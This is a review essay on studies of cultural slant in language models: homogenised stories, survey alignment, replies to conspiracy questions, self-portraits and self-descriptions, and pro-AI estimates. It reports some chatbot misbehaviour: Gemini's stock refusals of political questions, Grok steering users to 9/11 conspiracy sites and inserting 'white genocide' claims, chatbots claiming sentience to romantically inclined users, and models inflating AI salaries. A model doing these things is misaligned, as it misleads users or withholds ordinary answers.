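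Training changes the model itself, so users don't have to name a country each time. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik on survey answers from the five demographic groups it represented worst, holding out the question about God as the test. Fewer than 1,200 examples and 15 minutes on one graphics processor reduced the distance from human answers by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. However, the model's worst errors shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people, with no overlap between the lists of worst errors before and after training, a change that an overall average would have hidden.

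Fine-tuning can also make a model more accurate on average by making its answers more alike. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on answers from 14 countries, then asked them to answer as people of a given country, sex, class, education and so on. Every model's alignment with the real answers rose, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but its answers varied less from country to country. On the paper's measure of this diversity, real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 after it. One variant of Gemma 2 fell to 0.5.

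Fine-tuning mostly taught the models to give popular answers. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, the original models between 2.1 and 2.7, and the fine-tuned ones between 1.1 and 1.7. When asked how often people attend religious services, the fine-tuned models mostly gave the most common human answer, which only 39% of respondents had given. The training improved average alignment but made the Qwen models much worse at answering for one Nigerian profile, where alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

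Sometimes the models did not even choose the majority answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang interpret this as the models choosing a safe middle option close to most human answers. But under their own scoring rule, which gives partial credit for near misses, always answering "trust somewhat" would score about 0.80 on these figures, compared with 0.74 for the models' answer. Something else in the training must have led the models to choose "do not trust very much".

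The loss of variety fits the earlier finding that models fine-tuned on survey answers exaggerate the majority on familiar questions. The plots of stories that models write show a similar uniformity. The loss may be avoidable, since the six models had at most 9 billion parameters and Zhang, Xu and Zhang did not try preference training or any method designed to preserve variety. Still, their results show that if a developer reports only a higher alignment score for Nigeria, the model could be attributing the same opinion to nearly every Nigerian.

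## Studies of the stories and popular myths that models write

Many people ask chatbots to write something, but few ask them survey questions, such as how they would rate their national pride. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from the WildChat conversations, and 58% were for creative content. Writing a story also involves choices that questionnaires don't cover, such as who the hero is, what goes wrong and what counts as a happy ending.

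Fiction written by language models can suffer from stereotyping or homogenisation, which are easy to confuse. Stereotyping means giving members of a group the traits that popular opinion expects of them, while homogenisation is a loss of variety. A model that made every inventor a woman would avoid a stereotype, but its stories would still be monotonous. A model could also write fifty different plots and use Norwegian characters called Freya in all of them.

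### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 11,800 stories in January 2025, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed to match. They included "potential" because the model had often summarised existing novels without it.

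Most of the stories the researchers read had the same plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or comes home to one from the city. The town has lost touch with its traditions or is threatened by a drought or a property developer. She organises a festival or another community event, and the town recovers. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the heroine teaches everyone the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit often warns the heroine that people and nature are out of balance. Some heroines in the Indian stories leave their village to get an education, but many return.

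The national details were mostly superficial and repetitive. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories were titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American titles began with "The Last Train". Palestinian stories almost always featured an olive tree. They also mentioned soldiers and occupation, but the characters typically responded with murals, marches and festivals.

Rettberg and Wigers counted words by computer but identified the plots by reading. They read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled those of many other countries, where they found little new after the first ten stories. This is reasonable evidence of a common plot, though they don't report how many of the 11,800 stories follow it.

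The values in these stories differ from those found in the questionnaire studies. OpenAI's models gave survey answers like those of people in secular, individualist countries, and recent chatbots favoured personal choice when advising people about their families, but GPT-4o-mini's heroines give up careers in the city for heritage and community. A model can therefore express one set of values in a survey and another in a story, perhaps because it learned each from a different kind of text. The American plot resembles Hallmark Channel television films, and Rettberg and Wigers cite a New York Times count in which 40% of 424 such films had a heroine returning to her home town. They suspect that the plot comes from film summaries and self-published romances in the training data, but they could not test this.

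They also had no human writers to compare with the model. They point out that Askeladden, the hero of Norway's best-known folktales, leaves home, wins a princess by cunning and never goes back to save his village, but one folktale hero is weak evidence of what Norwegians write today. Fifty Norwegians given the same odd request might well have written about fjords and spirits too.

### People and models continue the same story

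In *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2024) gave people and models the same story-writing task, based on the myth of Pygmalion, who falls in love with a statue he has made. In one opening, a human created an artificial human and fell in love with it. In the other, a second human fell in love with the artificial one. Neither opening mentioned anyone's sex. In June 2019, before crowdworkers had access to chatbots, 250 Americans each continued one of the two openings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 continuations each in March 2023.

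All 330 texts treated the artificial human as a product of science or technology, whereas Ovid's Pygmalion is an artist. Beguš argues that the responses confirm that the myth pervades the imagination of both people and models. The responses are weak evidence for this, because the prompt already supplied the plot and the phrase "artificial human" suggests a laboratory. The details the writers added are more informative.

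In some respects the models' stories were less stereotyped than the crowdworkers'. A woman created the artificial human in 25% of the models' stories and 10% of the crowdworkers', and same-sex couples appeared in 12.5% of the models' stories and 7.3% of the crowdworkers'. GPT-4 wrote all of the models' same-sex romances and nearly all of their stories with female creators, so Beguš infers that OpenAI had trained it to be more egalitarian. But the models were no more likely than the crowdworkers to make the artificial human male, and their descriptions were still conventional. They mentioned intelligence 21 times each for female and male creations, but beauty 19 times for females and 3 times for males. The crowdworkers described male and female creations in much the same words.

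The models' plots were also far more alike. Typically, a brilliant inventor in a gleaming city creates a perfect being, society disapproves, and the couple prove that "love knows no boundaries". The people wrote about loneliness (25 stories) and grief (11), which the models did not. In one man's story, a perfect woman and a perfect man meet while shopping and leave their makers for each other. Many of the human stories were clumsy, and Beguš considers the weaker ones no better than the models'. These models avoided some gender stereotypes but still wrote similar plots, so a developer who reduces stereotypes won't necessarily make the plots more varied.

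Comparing the variety of 250 people with that of two models makes sense if millions of people get their stories from the same few models. It would be unfair as a contest between individual authors, because 250 people are bound to be more varied than two programs. Switching to another company's model might not add much variety. When Beguš repeated the experiment in May 2024 with Meta's Llama 3, its 50 stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's.

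### How often a plot comes back

Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!" ends with a policeman who refuses to tell a lost man the way to the station. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening and asked it 100 times to write an ending. The policeman never refused. He told the man to take the second left in 50 of the endings and the second right in 18, and 16 endings mentioned a bakery.

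To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues cut 100 human stories, and model stories written from the same openings, into short segments. They then followed these steps:

1. Stop a story after its first segment and have the model write 20 alternative continuations. Do the same after the second segment, the third and so on.
2. For each later segment of the original, have GPT-4 judge in how many of the 20 continuations a similar event occurs. Call that share *p*.
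3. Compute −ln *p*, which is larger for rarer events. An event in 10 of the 20 continuations scores 0.69, and an event in only one of them scores 3.0.
4. Average these scores over all the stopping points before the segment. Early ones count for more, because an event that the model produces after reading very little of the story is especially predictable.

Human stories scored more than 6 points higher than LLaMA-3's on average, but the size of that gap means little because it depends heavily on how the score treats events that never recur. The score uses a logarithm, and zero has no logarithm, so these events need a substitute value. Xu and colleagues seem to have used one in a million for events that recurred in none of 20 attempts, since the highest score in a published example is 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001). If they had used one in a hundred, the highest score would have been 4.6, and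 human stories would probably still have scored higher, but by much less.

The comparison also favors the model's own stories, because the score measures how well a model's continuations predict a story, and a model naturally predicts its own stories better than stories by people. Half of the human stories are a fair match because they came from Reddit users who had answered the same prompts, but the other half were Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. The study had only one human text for each opening, so it can't show how often people repeat one another, such as whether many people finishing Kafka's story would also send the man left at the bakery.

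A comparison between two models from different companies avoids this difficulty. LLaMA-3's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher against GPT-4's continuations than against LLaMA-3's own, so GPT-4's continuations matched the plots of those stories nearly as well as LLaMA-3's did.

### Newer models and longer stories

Both of those models are now old. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 on much longer fiction, averaging nearly 5,000 words. They took 10,272 published short stories, had another model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave that prompt to all five models. A model then answered 304 multiple-choice questions about each of the 61,608 stories. Some of the differences were large:

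| Feature of the story | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choices settle the outcome | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| References to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

In the typical model story, a decent person makes a choice, comes to terms with something and learns a lesson that the narrator spells out. A classifier given only such features of plot and character, and none of style, separated human from model stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. Removing clichés and purple prose from 278 of Gemini's stories hardly affected the classifier's performance.

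The study compares published stories, which have usually gone through several drafts and an editor, with a model's first attempt at a story from a summary of the premise. The human writers never saw these prompts, so they and the models weren't doing the same task. Russell and colleagues also instructed a model to look for features that tell the sources apart. The gaps in the table are real, but they are among the largest of many, and treating them as typical would exaggerate the overall difference between human and model fiction.

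Russell and colleagues' evidence on variety is more modest. On average, the human stories lay 33.2 units from their common centre, and a typical model's stories lay 27.4 units from theirs. The human story was also the most unusual of the six versions for 57.8% of the prompts, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. That figure partly reflects how they built the collection. They called a story unusual if it had few close neighbours, and model stories outnumbered human ones by five to one, so any story that resembled a model's had more neighbours. Individual models' stories also had distinctive features. GPT used gossip to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, and events in Claude's stories escalated less than those in the human stories or any other model's.

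### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues looked for similarities among models' open-ended answers, including slogans, advice and product descriptions. They gave 100 real requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A separate program turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1.

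When each of the 25 models the paper describes in detail answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

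Any two answers to the same question have something in common, so these numbers need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions, which the current version of their paper describes as only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter baseline consisting of pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Actual pairs of model answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are somewhat more similar than this baseline, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

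Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the metaphors for time fall into two groups. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 answers used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with some answers offering several metaphors. Among 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had shared with them, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% weaving. They are right about the number of groups, but answers are hardly more varied when nine in ten use the same image than when they fall into two groups. Their better argument is that answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so time is a poor example of how models usually behave.

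Neither team collected answers from people. "Time is a river" was a cliché long before chatbots, and perhaps half of a human sample would write it too. Without human answers for comparison, the similarity scores show that models repeat themselves and each other, but not that their answers are less varied than people's.

### Does a bare prompt ask for a generic story?

Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the stories were so similar because their prompt, which requested "a potential Norwegian story", for example, gave the model little to work with. In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, Elkins (2026) argues that many such findings reflect how researchers prompt models rather than what the models can do. She and a colleague had obtained livelier writing from the much weaker GPT-2 and GPT-3 by fine-tuning them on single authors and adjusting the sampling. She acknowledges that those experiments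 differed from the newer ones in almost every respect, so they can't show which change made the writing livelier.

Several researchers have tried other prompts, with mixed results:

- Xu and colleagues used 20 different instructions for their stories, and the uniqueness scores hardly changed (a standard deviation of 1.1). GPT-4 had written the instructions, so they may not have differed much from one another.
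- Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more varied, as measured by their embeddings.
- According to Elkins, a study by Hernandez Brito found that expert prompts changed which conventions appeared in the stories but did not reliably make readers find the plots more diverse.
- She also describes work in her own laboratory by Brigham, who found that models kept casting Indigenous characters as guardians of the environment after prompts had told them to avoid stereotypes.

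These results are consistent if a richer prompt mostly replaces one set of conventions with another. Each story's embedding would then differ from the default, but a reader who sees many of the stories would still recognise the pattern. Generating many candidates and selecting among them works better than enriching the prompt. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 candidates for each fragment of one story and kept the most unusual one, the score rose by 5.3 points, but this took 2,000 times as many model calls.

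The objection matters more for what models can do than for how they affect culture, since people who want a quick bedtime story don't write expert prompts. But a parent will usually mention details such as the child's name, the dog or a lost shoe, so studies that send a model the same bare one-sentence prompt thousands of times probably overstate the similarity of the stories people actually receive.

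### Novels in the training data

The shared plots would be easier to explain if developers disclosed what their models were trained on. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) reports that fiction made up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model. Elkins reports that Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used, contains about 60,000 works of fiction. Both figures come from Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic. Books3 includes books by Nobel laureates, self-published erotica, and novels set in the world of Dungeons & Dragons.

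Fiction makes up a much smaller share of a model's full training data. OpenAI published the makeup of GPT-3's training mixture in 2020. Two collections of books, which OpenAI never identified, each supplied 8% of the mixture. If a third of those books were fiction, as in LLaMA's case, fiction made up about 5% of the mixture. OpenAI has not released comparable figures for its newer models.

Even a small share of fiction in the training data could matter. Records from a lawsuit against Meta include an internal message that describes books as "actually more important than web data", but Elkins notes that the records don't show whether fiction in particular improved the models. Roland and So tested the effect of fiction more directly with BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. They compared a version trained on Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia and 7,000 novels, many of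 them romance and fantasy. They conclude that the novels mainly taught the model to invent plausible characters. This is a useful result about voice and character, but BERT is too limited to show where a chatbot's plots come from.

The variety of these books makes pretraining a less likely cause of the uniform plots, since a model trained on plenty of Kafka, erotica and dragon novels would have learned many kinds of ending. Post-training is a plausible reason why so few of them appear, and it was the source of the lighthouse stories in one open model. Elkins suggests that safety training may discourage conflict and transgression. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the bland treatment of war comes from both the filtering of training text and later training. Researchers could test the effect of post-training by giving a model the same story prompts before and after it. The story studies described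 here used finished chatbots, so they can't show whether the models reproduced the slant of their source text, amplified it or acquired it later.

### Conspiracy theories and the curious user

When a myth is a false popular belief, researchers can compare a model's answer with the evidence. In *Just Asking Questions* (2026), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in late 2024. They wrote 5 to 15 questions for each theory in the voice of someone "casually curious". Some questions were neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and others assumed the theory was true ("Why are chemtrails so harmful?"). Coders then noted, among other things, whether each reply countered the theory, treated it as equal to the evidence, or encouraged the user to look further into it.

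| Theory | Typical replies |
|---|---|
| Someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy | Non-committal, with rival theories beside the official account and encouragement to explore them |
| The US government was complicit in the 9/11 attacks; Barack Obama was born in Kenya; aircraft secretly spray harmful chemicals ("chemtrails"); Democrats created Hurricane Milton | Facts against the theory and references to reliable sources |
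| Elites are replacing white populations (the "Great Replacement"); Haitian immigrants were eating pets in the US | Facts against the theory, fewer references and the most open disapproval |
| The 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life was staged; Trump rigged the 2024 election | Weaker rebuttals and fewer references |

Responses varied as much between chatbots as between theories. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, most consistently countered claims and cited sources. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly about politics. Grok-2 Mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often presented both sides as if they were comparable. In its "Fun Mode", it joked about whether Trump had rigged the election without answering the question, and directed users to websites that promote 9/11 theories.

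The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones, so leading questions did not make them more agreeable. This is somewhat reassuring about their tendency to repeat users' views, but the researchers asked only single questions, and a determined believer would continue the conversation.

FitzGerald and colleagues think that companies protect their chatbots selectively, with most attention to racism and national traumas. They could not see the companies' rules, so this is a guess from the pattern of replies. It does explain why the chatbots rejected conspiracy theories about 9/11 but not those about Kennedy's assassination. The amount of conspiracy writing online cannot explain that difference, since both events have inspired decades of it. The Kennedy case also has more open questions, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the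 chatbots' caution may be warranted. The researchers also coded replies strictly. They objected to a ChatGPT reply that mentioned the CIA before Oswald, although it went on to say that there was no concrete evidence of CIA involvement. One of their scripted questions was why the CIA had killed Kennedy, so an early mention of the agency is unsurprising.

Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results are a poor guide to what a user would hear today. Later versions aren't necessarily more careful. FitzGerald and colleagues mention that in May 2025 Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

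## What chatbots say and show about AI itself

Chatbots also answer questions about AI, including themselves. Much of the text they learned from on this subject is about imaginary machines and was written long before chatbots existed.

### The human stock of AI stories and images

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) cites Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's observation that popular ideas about AI swing between hope and fear. Cave and Dihal also found that the more human machines look in stock pictures, the whiter they look.

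Many studies of such material use the term *socio-technical imaginary*, from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. It means a vision of a desirable future, built on science and technology, that a community shares, institutions support and people act out in public. An engineer's private daydream about robot doctors doesn't qualify, but it could become a socio-technical imaginary if hospitals and ministries adopted it. Because the future must be desirable, the definition excludes killer robots, though later writers also speak of dystopian imaginaries.

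*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examines 818 pictures from AI coverage in six German newspapers and magazines and finds that people were a more common subject than robots. The study tested a frequent complaint from critics that the press illustrates every article about AI with a humanoid robot. It also cites an automated analysis of articles on the website AI Topics, in which robots were the most common image, so robot pictures are more common in some sources than in others.

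### ChatGPT's portraits of itself

For *Your friendly AI assistant*, van Es and Nguyen (2024) asked ChatGPT for pictures of itself daily from 4 to 24 April 2024, using two paid accounts. "Create an image of yourself" produced 18 pictures before ChatGPT began to refuse, saying it had no physical form. "Represent yourself visually" produced 20 more, and "Envision yourself visually" produced two. After OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, van Es used the first prompt again and collected another ten pictures by 3 June. The researchers then looked for recurring themes in the 50 pictures and 58 written replies.

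The most obvious theme was human likeness, or *anthropomorphism*. Of the 50 pictures, 41 showed a human-like figure, three a brain, and six an interface, a dashboard or a symbol. In one, a smiling robot wearing a grey hoodie and a wristwatch works on a laptop. The written replies also sounded human, with phrases such as "I hope you like it!"

The pictures also looked futuristic. Silver and blue dominated, and holograms, glowing networks and views of outer space were common. One translucent figure had rays coming from its head like a halo, which van Es and Nguyen think gives it divine status.

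Van Es and Nguyen call the remaining theme "(social) intelligence". Books and screens full of data suggested knowledge, while smiles and large bright eyes suggested a friendly helper. They consider this friendliness distinctive of ChatGPT, since ordinary stock images of AI emphasise intelligence much more than helpfulness. Some of the figures had women's bodies, and the researchers compare them to voice assistants with female names and voices. They worry that such portraits lead people to trust the product too much and to forget that a company is storing their conversations, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

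The request partly explains the result. A language model has no appearance, so ChatGPT could only refuse or draw a symbol, and a human illustrator given the same request might well have drawn a robot too. The refusals were more accurate than the pictures, but ChatGPT stopped refusing after a slight change in wording.

The robots in the pictures seem to have come from ChatGPT's written instructions, not from DALL-E 3, the separate image generator that drew them. The evidence is the log of one account, *ChatGPT Visuals Researcher 1* (2024). On 28 May, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't draw images of itself, then wrote a description of a white robot with "expressive LED eyes" at a desk for the generator to draw. On 3 June, it searched six websites first, and its reply used their descriptions of digital avatars.

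Van Es and Nguyen studied only ChatGPT, using two accounts, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about chatbots in general. They found no significant difference between the accounts, but they couldn't rule out effects of location, language or personalisation, and they had too few pictures to compare the prompts. They also had no pictures made by people in response to the same prompts. The German press used robots less often, but a newspaper can print a photograph of an executive, while these prompts asked for a picture of the AI itself. So the study doesn't establish that ChatGPT exaggerated what was in its sources. It does suggest that ChatGPT favoured the hopeful images of AI that people have produced, because the researchers describe none of the menacing machines seen in films.

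### How models describe themselves in words

Written self-descriptions vary more. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of wording that can make a system seem human, based on 395 outputs that someone had described as human-like or harmful. Google's LaMDA wrote "I think I am human at my core", and Google's Gemini claimed to have conscious sensations when eating pizza. Meta AI denied having any "sinister intentions like the show Black Mirror", so even a denial can refer to science fiction. People reported these outputs because they found them striking, so the sample can't show how common such claims are.

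Newer studies suggest that a model's account of itself depends heavily on the prompt. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that one publicly released model gave three incompatible accounts of itself, depending on how the question was framed. An instruction about the format of the answer, which gave no hint about consciousness, reversed a third of the model's verdicts. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes a model reporting experiences after prompts direct its attention to its own processing. The paper leaves open whether any experience lies behind the reports.

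What chatbots say about themselves also varies with what the user says. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots claimed emotions or sentience in the logs of all but one participant. Such claims were 3.9 times more likely in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. These were unusual users, so the result is weak evidence of how chatbots respond to ordinary requests.

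Post-training also affects what models claim about themselves. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training made three small open models attribute less mind to themselves. It also made them attribute less mind to animals and give less religious answers, effects that were presumably unintended. A model's statement that it has no feelings is therefore weak evidence that it has none, just as LaMDA's statement is weak evidence that it was human.

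There seems to be no large study of the fiction that current models write about AI. The closest is Beguš's experiment with stories about an artificial human, but it used older models. Roland and So argue from their tests on BERT that fiction also shaped the voice chatbots use with their users. If they are right, a chatbot's "I" comes partly from fictional characters, even in conversations unrelated to fiction.

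### Advice and estimates that favour AI

Many people ask chatbots which career to choose. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether 11 current models favour AI when they give such advice. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered without web search.

The first experiment used 100 requests, each for five ranked recommendations, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place (its average position in those lists was 1.23). It appeared in nearly every list of subjects to study or companies to start, in 61% of the career lists and in 41% of the investment lists.

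This advice might be sound. There is no correct list of the five best companies to start, and AI may well belong at the top of one. The requests also asked for the best or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues mention another study in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. They therefore call the result "prominence" and use "bias" only for their other experiments, in which the models estimated numbers that can be checked against official records.

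An estimate can be wrong in a way that a recommendation can't easily be. A model might overestimate every salary, though, so an error about AI jobs alone would prove little. Trabelsi and colleagues instead compared errors about AI jobs with errors about similar jobs outside AI:

1. They took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 others from American labour records, matched by year, occupation, state, industry, working hours and wage level.
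2. Each model estimated the salary from the job's title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions.
3. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. After adjustment for the matching, the difference was 7.5 percentage points.
4. In 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers then exchanged the two titles and left every other detail the same. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the recorded pay of the AI jobs was only 2.7% higher.

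Suppose the ordinary job in a pair pays $100,000. Based on the records, the matching AI job would pay about $102,700. A model that estimated $100,000 under the ordinary title would estimate about $110,200 under the AI title, 7.3% more than the recorded difference justifies.

The comparison has a weakness because the recorded figure is the *prevailing wage*, a standard for typical pay in an occupation and area. Employers report it when they apply to hire certain foreign workers, but the salary they offer can be higher. Since the standard depends mainly on occupation, place and seniority, and the researchers had matched the jobs on much the same things, it may miss most of what employers pay extra for AI skills. Some of the excess could therefore be real. Trabelsi and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't know what a job would pay under the exchanged title. The exchange does show that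 the title alone moves the estimate by about a tenth.

In the last experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes had awarded in a year. The experiment compared 304 annual records of AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity, matched by size of institution, region, level of award and the previous year's figures. The models overestimated the AI programmes more, with a ratio of estimated to true numbers about 28% higher than for the matched programmes. If they put an ordinary computing programme at 10% above its true number, they would put a matched AI programme at roughly 41% above. General enthusiasm for technology is a less likely explanation, because the comparison programmes were also in computing.

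The 28% figure also needs caution. In 209 of the 608 records, the programme had no graduates that year, so the researchers added one to every number to calculate a ratio. A guess of two for a programme with no graduates then counts as a threefold overestimate. Some AI programmes may be so new that their first students haven't finished, which a model couldn't tell from the prompt. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the excess was 15%, which is probably the safer number.

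All 11 models leaned towards AI in both their salary and degree estimates. These estimates are better evidence of a slant than the recommendations are, because enthusiasm for AI as a career can't justify a wrong estimate. Trabelsi and colleagues write that the models amplified the real wage premium, but comparing the estimates with wage records can't show whether the models amplified what was in their training text. The researchers suggest that the slant may come from hype in the training text, instructions that tell a model it is an AI assistant, and raters who like ambitious answers, but they tested none of these explanations.

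### Which portrayals are myths?

Van Es and Nguyen speak of "misleading myths", in the sense of false beliefs. The portrayals combine claims of very different standing, however:

| Portrayal | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot has a glowing humanoid body, or eats pizza | False, since it is software running on computers in data centres |
| A chatbot has feelings or is conscious | Disputed, though most researchers surveyed in 2024 thought it unlikely for the systems of the time |
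| AI can handle a wide range of tasks, and outdo people at some intellectual work | Widely dismissed as hype in 2024, now accurate |
| AI will soon surpass people at nearly everything | A forecast, which may turn out true or false |
| AI jobs pay far more than similar jobs | Exaggerated by the official wage standard, less certain for actual salaries |

A single picture can contain several of these claims. On 20 April 2024, ChatGPT portrayed itself as a humanoid robot working at several screens filled with code. ChatGPT still has no such body, but language models have since learned to write and run software with little supervision, so the picture's suggestion about what they can do is now more accurate than the objection to it.

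Some scholars treat it as settled that AI isn't conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), for example, discusses the benefits that users may get from "(falsely) believing in AI consciousness". The word "falsely" reflects a common view, not an established fact. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that consciousness researchers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious.

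The best evidence of how opinion is divided is a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). The median researcher put the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience at 1%, and the chance that they would have it by 2100 at 70%. The public's medians were 5% and 60%. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12%, far above their median, so a minority must have thought it much more likely. These are opinions, and the systems have changed since, but the results are hard to reconcile with calling belief in AI subjective experience a plain error.

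Bareis makes a similar argument about forecasts of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He studied company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, and argues that they turned chatbots into a spectacle of apocalypse or salvation. He defines hype as the staging of an "exaggerated and implausible" rise in value. Yet he doesn't assess whether the forecasts are plausible, because he thinks people who spread hype don't care whether it is true. His argument, like Farrell and Shalizi's history of the Singularity, may explain why a prediction spread, but it gives no reason to think the prediction is false.

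A speaker's motives are a poor guide to whether a claim about AI is true. Bareis has good grounds for suspicion when a chief executive praises his own product, but his list of prominent voices also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists known for warning about AI. Van Es and Nguyen add that debates about superhuman AI distract from the harm that automation does now. That claim about public attention could be tested, but even if it were true, it would have no bearing on whether superhuman AI is coming. Scholars who call superhuman AI a myth are also making a forecast, and events since 2024 have counted against the more dismissive versions of it.

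### Expectations that change a conversation

A flattering picture of AI matters to public debate only if people respond to it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested how people respond to a chatbot when they already have an idea of what it is like. They divided 310 people into three groups and told one that a mental health companion had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and the third that it was manipulative. About half of each group then talked to a program based on GPT-3, and the rest to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

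Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that 88% of those who heard that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who heard that it had no motives. Only 44% believed that it was manipulative. The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction* gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What people heard beforehand | Trustworthiness of GPT-3 | Quality of GPT-3's mental health advice | Trustworthiness of ELIZA |
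|---|---|---|---|
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 |
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 |

The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the descriptions must have caused the differences for GPT-3. The warning reduced trust but hardly affected people's opinion of the advice. People thought poorly of ELIZA whichever description they heard.

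Pataranutaporn and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a trusting user writes more warmly and the chatbot replies in kind. The evidence for this is weaker. They grouped the conversations by people's final beliefs about the chatbot, which weren't randomly assigned, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused suspicion rather than resulted from it. Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both sides became more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who thought it was caring, GPT-3's messages became slightly more positive by one of two measures, but the users' messages did not.

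In Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, Pataranutaporn traces people's expectations to films such as *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*, and his own good opinion of robots to *Doraemon*, a cartoon about a helpful robot cat. A chatbot that introduces itself as a friendly assistant might have the same effect as the "caring" description. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers, rather than the chatbot, gave the descriptions, and the chatbot was an early one. Separately, the stories about AI that models learned may affect how the models themselves behave.

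### The missing experiment

There seem to be no published experiments in which a chatbot describes AI to users and researchers then measure whether the users' views of AI change. Several studies come close, but each lacks part of this design.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used written articles instead of a chatbot in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They analysed the answers of 815 people in the United States, most of whom had read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these articles used human-like wording ("how they think") and half used plain wording ("the mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little or no difference to nearly all the opinions measured, including those on AI's effect on society and its ability to replace doctors. But 97 people who read warnings about catastrophic risks came away with a lower opinion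 of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It remained unclear whether the warnings made them more afraid of losing control over AI.

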